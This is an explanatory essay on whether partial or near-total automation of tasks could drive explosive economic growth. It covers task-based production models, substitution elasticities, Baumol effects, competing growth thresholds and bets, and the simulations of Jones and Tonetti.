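# Whether partial or near-total automation of tasks drives explosive economic growth

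## What counts as automation and what counts as explosive growth

Economists, forecasters and AI developers disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth, and mainly about how fast the economy would grow if machines took over half, nine tenths or all of the work that people now do. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) includes a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. It also includes one from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, which has suggested that growth could pass 20 per cent a year once certain preconditions hold.

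For comparison, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time without shifting the long-run average. Anyone forecasting 20 per cent growth therefore has to explain why AI would do what these technologies did not. People disagree partly about that explanation and partly because they use "automation" and "explosive" to mean different things.

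### Tasks and how they combine

Growth economists usually break work down into tasks. A task is a unit of work needed to make a good, deliver a service or produce an idea, and either a person or a machine can do it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the examples of tilling the soil and planting the seed. Tilling stayed the same task as farmers went from hand tools to an ox and plough and then to a tractor with satellite guidance. Automation is the switch from people to machines on a given task, and in Jones and Tonetti's model a firm switches when a machine can do the task more cheaply than a person.

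The automation share, written β, is the fraction of all tasks that machines do. If a farm's work consists of ten tasks and machines do seven, β is 0.7. Jones (2025) describes jobs as bundles of tasks that depend on one another, and mentions radiology, where software may take over a large part of the bundle and the doctor does the rest. So β can rise substantially without any occupation disappearing.

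Under partial automation, machines do some tasks but people still do a substantial share, as in a supermarket with self-checkout tills where staff stack the shelves and deal with complaints. Under near-total automation, machines do all tasks or all but a few per cent. Both definitions depend on which tasks are counted. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, so the automated share, β, can only go up. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, summarises work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which researchers also invent new tasks for people. β can then stay constant if new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. "Ninety per cent automated" could therefore mean ninety per cent of the tasks people do today, or ninety per cent of the tasks that will exist by then.

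The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) define it through prices. If one thing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, buyers raise the quantity they buy of it, relative to the other, by σ per cent. Handmade and factory-made goods replace each other well, so when factories made their goods cheap, people bought so many more of them that factory goods took a larger share of household spending. A thousand extra left shoes are worth nothing to somebody with one right shoe, so σ between left and right shoes is zero.

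When something's relative price falls, relative spending on it rises if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one. Suppose the relative price halves. If σ is 2, buyers take four times as much of it relative to everything else, and their relative spending on it doubles. If σ is 0.5, they take only about 1.4 times as much, and relative spending falls by about 30 per cent. Food behaves as it would with σ below one, which is why households spent a smaller share of their income on it as it became plentiful.

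When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, every task is essential. Even with unlimited amounts of some tasks, total output stays finite because the other tasks limit it. A task that is essential and hard to speed up is a bottleneck, or what Jones calls a weak link. Substitution within a task is different from substitution between tasks. A combine harvester can fully replace people threshing grain by hand, but no number of harvesters can replace planting the seed.

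A low σ leads to the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, in which spending and workers move towards the activities whose productivity grows slowly. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives the example of clothing. The average American family in the nineteenth century owned one or two changes of clothes per person, and people bought many more as clothes became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century their closets were full, so further price cuts shrank clothing's share of spending. The savings went to health care, education and recreation, where much of the work still needs people. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* explains that wages add to the effect, because employers in slow-improving lines of work must match the pay that fast-improving ones can offer, which makes their services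 more expensive.

Overall growth slows when a fast-growing activity's share of spending falls. An economy that spends half its income on an activity growing at 10 per cent a year and half on one growing at 1 per cent grows at 5.5 per cent. If the fast activity becomes so cheap that it accounts for only a tenth of spending, the economy grows at 1.9 per cent, even though both activities are growing at the same rates as before.

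The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. A bakery that has $100 left after paying for flour and energy, and pays $53 of it in wages, has a labour share of 53 per cent. The figure for the United States is close to that, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The labour share is not a reliable guide to β. Aghion and colleagues show that automating more tasks raises the share of income going to machines, while the falling price of what machines produce lowers it.

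Total factor productivity growth is the growth in output not explained by more labour or capital. If a bakery finds a better recipe and gets 5 per cent more bread from the same bakers and ovens, its total factor productivity has risen by 5 per cent. Doubling its staff and ovens to bake twice as much bread would leave its total factor productivity unchanged.

### How fast is explosive?

Most writers use "explosive growth" to mean growth at roughly ten times today's pace, but their exact tests differ, and who is right depends on the test. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require a year in which world output exceeds 130 per cent of its highest previous annual level, so merely recovering from a crash does not count. Their figure follows an earlier report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy, which defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent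 a year. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth, has bet money on nearly the same test. He has until 2043 to win, and a 30 per cent jump in world energy consumption would also count, according to the terms reprinted in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu proposed a different test. Growth is explosive if it is at least ten times the past century's average annual rate for a decade or more. Clancy calculated that income per person would then grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, making about ninety years of ordinary progress in ten. A decade at that rate would fail the 130 per cent test, which Besiroglu has also used, while a single year of 31 per cent growth followed by a return to normal would pass it but fail the ten-year test.

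The 20 and 30 per cent figures differ partly because they start from different growth rates. The 20 per cent figure is ten times the 2 per cent growth of American income per person. Davidson's 30 per cent is ten times the typical growth rate of total output, about 3 per cent, and total output also rises when the population does.

By 2026 much of the debate had moved to a lower threshold, "double-digit growth". *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists some of the predictions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 per cent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of 30 per cent and beyond. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100 per cent a year. The phrase therefore covers predictions that differ by a factor of ten. Moll and Imas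 think AI will spread slowly through the economy, and they consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet between the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who bet that explosive growth will happen, and Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, who bet that it won't. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. Only humans count towards the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems. MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent. The 15 per cent threshold is low by the usual definitions, about half of what Erdil and Besiroglu require, but the deadline is close.

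### Levels and rates

Because people have poor intuitions about growth rates, Moll and Imas suggest first estimating how many times richer the economy will be in 15 years, then working back to the rate. If output multiplies by m over T years, the annual growth rate is m^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 per cent a year. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires 16.6 per cent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its present size.

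| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 times | 237 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,620 times |

These figures assume that the faster growth starts at once. Moll and Imas point out that if growth picks up gradually, it must be faster in later years to reach the same level of output. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, doubling output by year 15 takes 6.1 per cent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes almost 25 per cent. These calculations show how large a rise in output a forecast of 30 per cent growth implies, though Moll and Imas say that nothing in standard growth theory rules out such rates.

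### Four distinctions

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from the term "human-level AI". Some people mean software that can do any desk job. Davidson's model, as Understanding AI notes, assumes machines that can replace workers across the whole economy, including robots that can fix a leaking toilet or look after toddlers. In an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), all cognitive labour makes up 50 per cent of the economy's inputs. AI that did all of it would still only partially automate the economy, so a claim about full automation would not yet apply.

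A burst of growth is also different from a lasting acceleration. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a burst. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it, and once everyone had it, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. Whether a one-off gain like this counts as explosive depends on how quickly it arrives. A tenfold rise in output works out at 16.6 per cent a year over 15 years, 4.7 per cent over 50 years and 2.3 per cent over a century. Theorists also use "explosion" in a stricter sense. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, a growth explosion means that the growth rate rises without limit, or that output approaches infinity at a finite date. An economy that settled at a constant 25 per cent a year would not qualify, although it would easily meet Besiroglu's ten-year test.

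The effect of automation on growth also depends on whether machines produce goods or do research. When machines replace people in producing goods, the economy gains an accumulable input, meaning one that it can increase by investing part of its output. More output then pays for more machines, which produce more output, whereas investment can't expand the supply of human workers in the same way. Automated research has a further effect because any number of firms can use a new idea at once. Trammell and Korinek describe the two cases as capital that can "self-replicate" and capital that can "self-improve", and find that growth speeds up most when both happen together. A forecast that relies on automated research can be wrong even if all factory work is automated.

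Finally, β measures what people use a technology for, which can lag behind what the technology can do. By AEI's account, electricity began to spread in the 1890s, overtook steam power around 1920 and finished spreading only in the 1940s. For most of those fifty years, factories used far less of the technology than they could have. Moll and Imas rely heavily on this gap. They describe themselves as extremely bullish about what AI systems will be able to do, but still call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Evidence that AI can do a task well therefore doesn't show that the task has been automated, unless there is also evidence that firms have handed it over to AI.

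Jones and Tonetti, like Moll and Imas, think the tasks left to people will keep growth well below explosive rates for at least the next decade. Besiroglu thinks automating a large share of all tasks, perhaps three quarters, within a few decades would be enough for a burst of explosive growth. Clancy thinks growth will explode only if machines come to do practically everything or take over tasks far faster than they ever have.

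## How automating a share of tasks moves workers and spending

Economists on all sides of the dispute mostly use the same task-based model of production. When machines take over some tasks, the size of the gain depends heavily on whether the people who used to do them move to other work or stay idle. Clancy, in his debate with Besiroglu, explains why with an example based on a model by Aghion and colleagues.

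In the example, inventing new technologies involves many tasks, from developing theories and running experiments to figuring out how to manufacture the results, and none of them can be skipped. Suppose machines take over half of these tasks and finish them almost instantly, while the people who used to do them live on unemployment pay or a basic income. Technological progress doesn't speed up, because the other half of the tasks takes as long as before. Clancy compares this to an assembly line where some workers are very fast but the slowest sets the pace. Now suppose the displaced people retrain for the tasks that machines can't do. Each of those tasks then has twice as many people and takes half the time, so progress is twice as fast.

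Clancy's example optimistically assumes that retrained workers are as good as the people already doing the work, and that doubling the number of workers always halves the time. But the same arithmetic applies to a factory or a whole economy. If machines take over a share β of the tasks, the same workforce can put 1/(1−β) times as many people on each remaining task. That is twice as many when β is 50 per cent, ten times as many at 90 per cent and twenty times at 95 per cent. In the production of goods, this causes a one-off rise in the level of output. In Clancy's example, it doubles the speed of invention, which raises growth for as long as the faster pace lasts.

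### The ceiling when workers move

In Clancy's example, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all, so σ is zero. Growth models usually allow a little substitution. A hospital with free, unlimited scans can catch some illnesses earlier and so get more health out of the same nursing hours, though it still can't run without nurses. In its simplest form, the production function that Aghion and colleagues and Jones and Tonetti use is

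Y = [β·m^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)·h^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, m is the amount machines produce of each automated task, and h is the amount people produce of each remaining task. As before, β is the automation share and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is constant regardless of the amount of each task. The expression is a kind of average of m and h, weighted by the number of tasks of each type. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so scarce tasks pull the average down sharply. The outer exponent reverses the inner one, so doubling the amount of every task doubles output.

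At σ = 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the function simplifies to 1/(β/m + (1−β)/h). If machines do half the tasks and produce 100 units of each, while people produce 1 unit of each of the others, output is 1.98, compared with an ordinary average of 50.5.

The ceiling on output follows in a few steps. Before automation people do every task, and we can set the amount of each task, and therefore total output, to 1. Machines then take over a share β and the workers spread evenly over the rest, which raises h to 1/(1−β). Now let the automated tasks become free, so that m grows without limit. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the machine term drops out of the bracket and leaves

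Y = [(1−β)·h^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1−β))^(σ/(1−σ)) · h

Substituting 1/(1−β) for h gives the ceiling:

Y = (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

If the displaced workers stay idle, h remains at 1 and output rises by a factor of (1/(1−β))^(σ/(1−σ)). If they move to other tasks, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−β). The table gives both results as multiples of output before any automation.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move |
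|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

Raising the automated share of tasks from 90 to 95 per cent adds far more to the ceiling on output than automating the first 50 per cent did, because the ceiling depends on the share of tasks people still do. Each halving of that share multiplies the ceiling by 2.7 if σ is 0.3 and by 4 if σ is 0.5. The choice of σ matters just as much, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline. For an economy that has automated 95 per cent of its tasks, they quote the gain when workers stay in their original tasks, which is 3.6 times at that value. Their production function gives 72 times once workers have moved to the remaining tasks.

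Whether gains of this size amount to explosive growth depends on how long they take. A 27-fold rise means growth of 24.5 per cent a year if it takes 15 years and 11.6 per cent if it takes 30. After that, the economy grows further only if people get better at their tasks or machines take over more of them.

The gain from automating more tasks also depends on how plentiful machines are. Aghion and colleagues point out that automating another task spreads the existing machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. In their model, this raises output only if each automated task already gets more machine work than each remaining task gets human work. An economy short of computer chips would gain little from handing more tasks to AI until it had built more chips.

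### What automation adds if nobody moves

Jones and Tonetti ask how much larger today's GDP would be if machines did some group of existing tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of all spending, output rises by the factor

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The exponent is the same as for idle workers in the table above, but the formula uses a share of spending instead of the share of tasks. When s is small, the gain is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1−σ).

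Jones and Tonetti apply this first to software, which they put at about 2 per cent of GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 0.9 per cent if σ is 0.3, by about 2 per cent if it is 0.5 and by 6 per cent even if it is 0.75. The estimate of software's share is based on the output of the publishing industry, which includes software companies, so it leaves out programmers who work for banks, hospitals and car makers. Counting them would raise the GDP gain only about in proportion to the share. If the share were 4 per cent, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4 per cent.

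Their other case is automating all cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. They report an output gain of 18 per cent at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives closer to 19. At σ = 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and at σ = 0.75 output more than triples.

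The gain from unlimited free cognitive work is only 19 per cent in large part because the calculation assumes that cognitive workers, who earn half of all wages, produce nothing after losing their old tasks. If they instead took up the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour on those tasks would double. At σ = 0.3, with the stock of other machines unchanged, output would then rise by 48 per cent. If investment doubled those machines as well, output would reach about 2.4 times its present level. Accountants can't become electricians or nurses in a few months, so the 19 per cent is probably the better guide to the first years and the higher figures to what might follow.

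The two formulas also start from different places. The one with β measures output against an economy in which people do everything by hand. The one with s measures it against today's economy, which has been automating for two centuries. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines did about 81 per cent of tasks in American private business in 2023 but earned only 42 per cent of its income. (They had an AI system go through lists of tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one, so the 81 per cent is rough.)

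If σ is 0.3 and people are equally good at every task, automating 81 per cent of tasks can raise output to at most 10.7 times that of the hand-work economy. Applying the other formula to the 42 per cent of income gives a possible further gain of only 26 per cent. The two results agree because the economy already produces about 8.5 times the hand-work level, and a further 26 per cent takes it to 10.7. Using the β formula to forecast what AI will add would count the gains from tractors and power looms twice.

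On the same assumptions, raising the automated share of tasks from 81 to 90 per cent, with all machine work practically free, would still roughly triple today's output. If that took 15 years, growth would average 8 per cent a year. Reaching 95 per cent in the same time would mean average growth of about 15 per cent a year. Growth accelerates much more slowly in Jones and Tonetti's own simulations that extend the historical pattern, because machines there take over new tasks gradually and improve at a limited rate.

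### Where the spending goes

Machines can do four fifths of the tasks and earn well under half the income because their output is cheap. In the task model, spending on automated tasks relative to spending on human ones equals

(β/(1−β)) · (m/h)^((σ−1)/σ)

A rise in β increases this ratio. When σ is below one, a rise in m reduces it. At σ = 0.5, if machine output grows fivefold relative to human output, its relative price falls to a twenty-fifth of its previous level, and relative spending on it falls to a fifth. The next table shows both effects at this value of σ, with workers free to move and amounts measured against an economy without machines.

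| Share of tasks automated | Amount of each automated task | Total output | Automated tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 50% | 10 | 3.3 | 17% |
| 50% | 100 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 90% | 100 | 53 | 47% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 92 | 8% |

When half the tasks are automated, increasing the amount of each automated task from 10 to 100 units raises total output by less than a fifth, and the automated tasks' share of spending falls almost to zero. When 90 per cent are automated, output comes near its ceiling of 100 only once the economy produces about a thousand times the original amount of each automated task. The very large numbers in the earlier table therefore require both a high automation share and an enormous expansion of machine work.

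Computing has followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American private-business income paid to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom, and has fallen since 2000 to 3.0 per cent. They take this as a sign that σ is below one. The evidence is only suggestive, because computers also took over many new tasks in those years, which by itself would have raised their share.

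Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, uses corn chips as an example. Combine harvesters and other machines have brought the price of corn at the farm down to about 10 cents a pound, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs around $4. The difference mostly pays for transport, storage, processing, packaging and shops, which all still need a good deal of human work. Even if harvesting became free, the chips would cost almost the same.

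Aghion and colleagues describe a race between wider automation and cheaper machine output. Either effect can dominate, and they say economists don't know enough about how automation happens to predict which will.

### When an automated industry hires more people

A falling share of spending suggests a falling share of jobs, but industries have often automated heavily and taken on workers at the same time. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, explains this with a short formula:

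L = D(p)/A

Employment in an industry equals the quantity customers buy at the current price divided by output per worker. If output per worker doubles, employment holds steady only if customers buy twice as much. Employment therefore rises when demand grows faster than output per worker. In American cotton mills in the nineteenth century, output per worker rose nearly 30-fold while cloth consumption rose 100-fold, so employment grew.

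If competition forces firms to sell at cost, and labour is the main cost, the price equals the wage divided by output per worker, A. A 1 per cent rise in A therefore lowers the price by about 1 per cent. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Employment then changes by ε − 1 per cent, so it grows if ε is above one and shrinks if ε is below one.

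Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans's essay on when that would be true, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. If the software is free and each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, the price of legal work falls to a tenth. With a price elasticity of demand (ε) of 0.5, clients buy about 3.2 times as much legal work and the profession keeps only a third of its lawyers. If ε is 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and the profession triples. Amodei's prediction is exactly right for a profession only when ε is one, because employment then stays the same.

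Automation can change the quality of a service as well as its price. Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe a "focus mechanism", in which people who spend less time on routine work can give more attention to what is left. A radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans, for example, can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. If that makes the service better, customers may want more of it even at the same price. Gans also draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson showing that pay and employment can move in opposite directions. When software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the harder work that remains may pay better but suit fewer people. When software takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall.

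*Automation and jobs* (Bessen 2019) uses two centuries of data on textiles, steel and cars to examine why jobs in these industries grew along with productivity for so long and then declined. Bessen argues that when a product is expensive, most of its possible uses aren't worth the price, so each price cut opens up many of them. Once it is cheap, people already have nearly all they want, so further cuts add little demand. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for American steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

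This history doesn't fit easily with a task model in which σ is always below one. In such a model, demand for the output of any single task has an elasticity of about σ, so workers leave an activity as soon as machines there improve. Demand for steel and cars had an elasticity above one for decades. This may be partly because a new product often replaces an older way of doing the same thing, as cars replaced horses, which the task model treats as substitution within a task. Still, the model describes mature industries better than young ones. A new and still expensive AI service could attract more spending and more workers for some years as its price fell.

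Bessen's formula also applies only when every unit of output takes some human work. If machines do everything, output per worker is undefined and employment is zero however much customers buy. Bessen thinks past automation rarely replaced human work completely.

### Automating some steps or all of them

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, studies what happens when machines take over the last human step in a complex task. The modeled task has two essential steps. Machines and people can replace each other within a step, but doing more of one step does little to make up for doing less of the other. Growiec calls automation partial when machines can do only the first step, and full when they can do both, though they are relatively better at the first.

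A numerical example with 100 workers and a σ of 0.5 between the steps shows how partial and full automation differ. In step one, a machine does as much as a worker. In step two, machines are useless under partial automation, while under full automation nine machines do as much as one worker. Output and wages start at 100.

| Machines | Partial: output | Partial: wage | Partial: labour share | Full: output | Full: wage | Full: labour share |
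|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 300 | 225 | 75% | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 900 | 360 | 324 | 90% | 450 | 225 | 50% |
| 2,100 | 382 | 364 | 95% | 750 | 225 | 30% |

The first 100 machines gradually move workers from step one to step two. Output doubles, but wages don't rise, because workers in step one still compete directly with machines. All the extra income goes to the machines' owners. Once everybody is in step two, additional machines make step one plentiful and step two scarce, so employers bid up wages and the labour share recovers.

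The two cases are identical up to 300 machines. Beyond that, under partial automation, wages and the labour share keep rising, but output can never exceed 400, the same fourfold ceiling as when half the tasks are automated at σ = 0.5. Under full automation, wages in step two are by then high enough to make machines worth using there too. Output then grows for as long as the economy adds machines, while wages stop rising at 225 and the labour share falls towards zero. Growiec finds that if machines and people are imperfect substitutes within a step, wages keep growing under full automation, but more slowly than output.

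The early fall in the labour share matches Benjamin Jones's warning about machines that are only slightly better than people. They replace workers without making anything much cheaper, so workers lose income and gain little as customers. Jones and Tonetti show why machines often start out this way. A firm switches to a machine as soon as it costs no more than a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first, and the savings come later as the machine improves. Benjamin Jones therefore hopes that if AI outperforms people at a task, it will do so by a wide margin.

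Growiec illustrates the difference with photography. Kodak automated parts of its work for decades while its workforce grew to a peak of nearly 145,300 people. Instagram, which launched in 2010 with a tiny staff, let users share pictures without any human work between taking the photo and seeing it. The comparison is loose, since Instagram relies on phones and data networks that other companies' workers make and maintain. Growiec's other example, Amazon replacing the bookseller Borders, is even weaker, because people still pack and deliver many of the books.

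The model also leaves out differences in skill. Growiec notes that partial automation can cause unemployment too if some displaced workers lack the skills for step two. But people might keep inventing new tasks that machines can't yet do, which would preserve some demand for labour even after machines had learned all the old ones.

Growiec's labour share climbs towards 100 per cent under partial automation only because machines can never do step two. In Aghion and colleagues' example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so people's share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it. The labour share settles at around two thirds because the few tasks left to people are so expensive. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, tasks are just as hard to substitute for one another, but capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent.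 Machines in their model learn from data and improve without limit at every task, so the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the falling price of machine output.

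## The view that unautomated tasks keep growth slow

In Aghion and colleagues' example of steady automation, the economy approaches full automation, but growth never speeds up. The capital share, the part of national income that doesn't go to workers, levels off at about a third. Aghion and colleagues conclude that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth, however good the economy gets at everything else.

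Charles Jones presents the same idea to a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Conversable Economist recounts the essay's main illustration, the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle, and would have exploded even if every other part had been perfect. Jones also notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

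Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In Jones's slides for a talk in May 2026, the changes from AI take thirty years instead of five but are still much larger than those the internet brought between 1990 and 2020. The slides also include the gloomier possibility that electricity, engines and semiconductors only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same for a while longer.

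### Steady growth on the way to full automation

Aghion and colleagues wanted to explain why past automation hadn't raised growth. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, σ is in effect equal to one, and income per person grows at the rate g/(1−α), where g is the rate at which technology in general improves and α is the capital share, which rises as machines take over more tasks. If g is 1 per cent, income grows by 1.5 per cent a year when the capital share is a third and by 10 per cent when it is nine tenths. By that model, two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and the capital share, but in the United States both stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

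With σ below one, each halving of the human share of tasks multiplies the ceiling on output by the same factor. Output therefore grows at a constant rate if every halving takes equally long and investment supplies enough machines for the newly automated tasks.

| Years to halve the human share of tasks | Growth per year, σ = 0.3 | Growth per year, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 7.2% |
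| 10 | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 32.0% |

At σ = 0.3, growth of 2 per cent means that the share of tasks not yet automated halves every 50 years, so automation goes from 80 to 90 per cent in one half-century and from 90 to 95 per cent in the next. Explosive growth would require that share to halve about every five years. Aghion and colleagues assume a constant pace of automation and leave out all other technological progress. Their example therefore shows that near-total automation is compatible with slow growth, but it does not establish how fast automation will actually proceed.

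### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti built a model that generates the pace of automation instead of assuming it. In the model, the economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas make machines better at their tasks, and they improve people too, but much more slowly. As machines improve, they take over more tasks. Output rises, which pays for more machines and more research. Jones and Tonetti call this cycle a flywheel.

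The feedback loop is slowed because tasks substitute poorly for one another (σ is again 0.3) and because ideas get harder to find. In the paper's equation, once the stock of ideas has doubled, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep that stock growing at the same rate.

They run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, when machines' productivity at a given task grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer and electronics industry between 1987 and 2017, where the gap was 9.5 points. People get better at their tasks by 0.5 per cent a year in both, a figure that Jones and Tonetti say they chose "via introspection". These are the results in their draft of March 2026:

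| | Based on private business | Based on the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

A gain of 13 per cent over trend after forty years amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be hard to notice amid ordinary booms and recessions. The equations allow infinite income because they contain no limits on land, energy or materials. In practice, reaching infinite income by a given date means that growth passes 30 per cent, and any other threshold, some time before then.

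Both simulations start in 2020. In the computer-industry version, the economy grows by more than 4 per cent a year from the start, a rate the United States has not sustained since 2020. The simulation's dates are therefore more useful as numbers of years after such progress begins. Growth reaches 6 per cent after ten years and almost 10 per cent after twenty, and the explosion comes in less than forty.

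### What happens to the last tasks

The long-run outcome depends on the tasks that are hardest for machines. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, including helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. They simulate three possibilities.

| The last tasks | Capital share | Long-run growth |
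|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | Falls to zero | 0.5% a year |
| Machines eventually do every task | Rises to 100% | Explosive |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | 19% a year with the private-business numbers, explosive with the computer-industry ones |

If people always do some tasks, machine output eventually becomes so plentiful that it is almost worthless, and nearly all income goes to workers. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, well below today's 2 per cent. If machines do everything, the economy can expand all its inputs by investing, so no input limits growth. But with the private-business numbers, the growth paths in all three cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

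When the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If total output grows by 1 per cent, the extra research and automation eventually raise income per person by Φ per cent. That increase raises total output again, and so on. When Φ is below one, each round is smaller than the one before, and growth settles at

Φ·n/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. When Φ is above one, each round is larger and growth explodes. The private-business numbers give a Φ of 0.95, so with population growth of 1 per cent, income per person eventually grows by 19 per cent a year. Even the simulation behind the slow-growth headline therefore ends up close to explosive growth, but it gets there extremely slowly.

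The 19 per cent itself deserves little weight, because tiny changes in Φ have large effects on it. A Φ of 0.90 gives 9 per cent, and anything from one upwards gives an explosion. Jones and Tonetti offer a way to estimate Φ from data:

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + x/(1−σ)) / initial growth of total output

Here x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5 per cent, output growing by 3 per cent and σ at 0.3, Φ passes one when x is 1.75 per cent. The paper's estimate of x is 1.7 per cent, but this also rests on an AI system's judgement and is too imprecise to distinguish 1.7 from 1.75 per cent. The forecast for the next fifty years is more reliable, because an economy with a Φ just above one also accelerates very slowly.

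With the computer-industry numbers, Φ is about 2, yet growth takes almost forty years to explode. In a simplified version of the model, growth explodes after 1/((Φ−1)·g) years, where g is the initial growth rate, which gives 23 years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the longer delay in the full model to the tasks people still do, which hold output down until nearly all tasks are automated.

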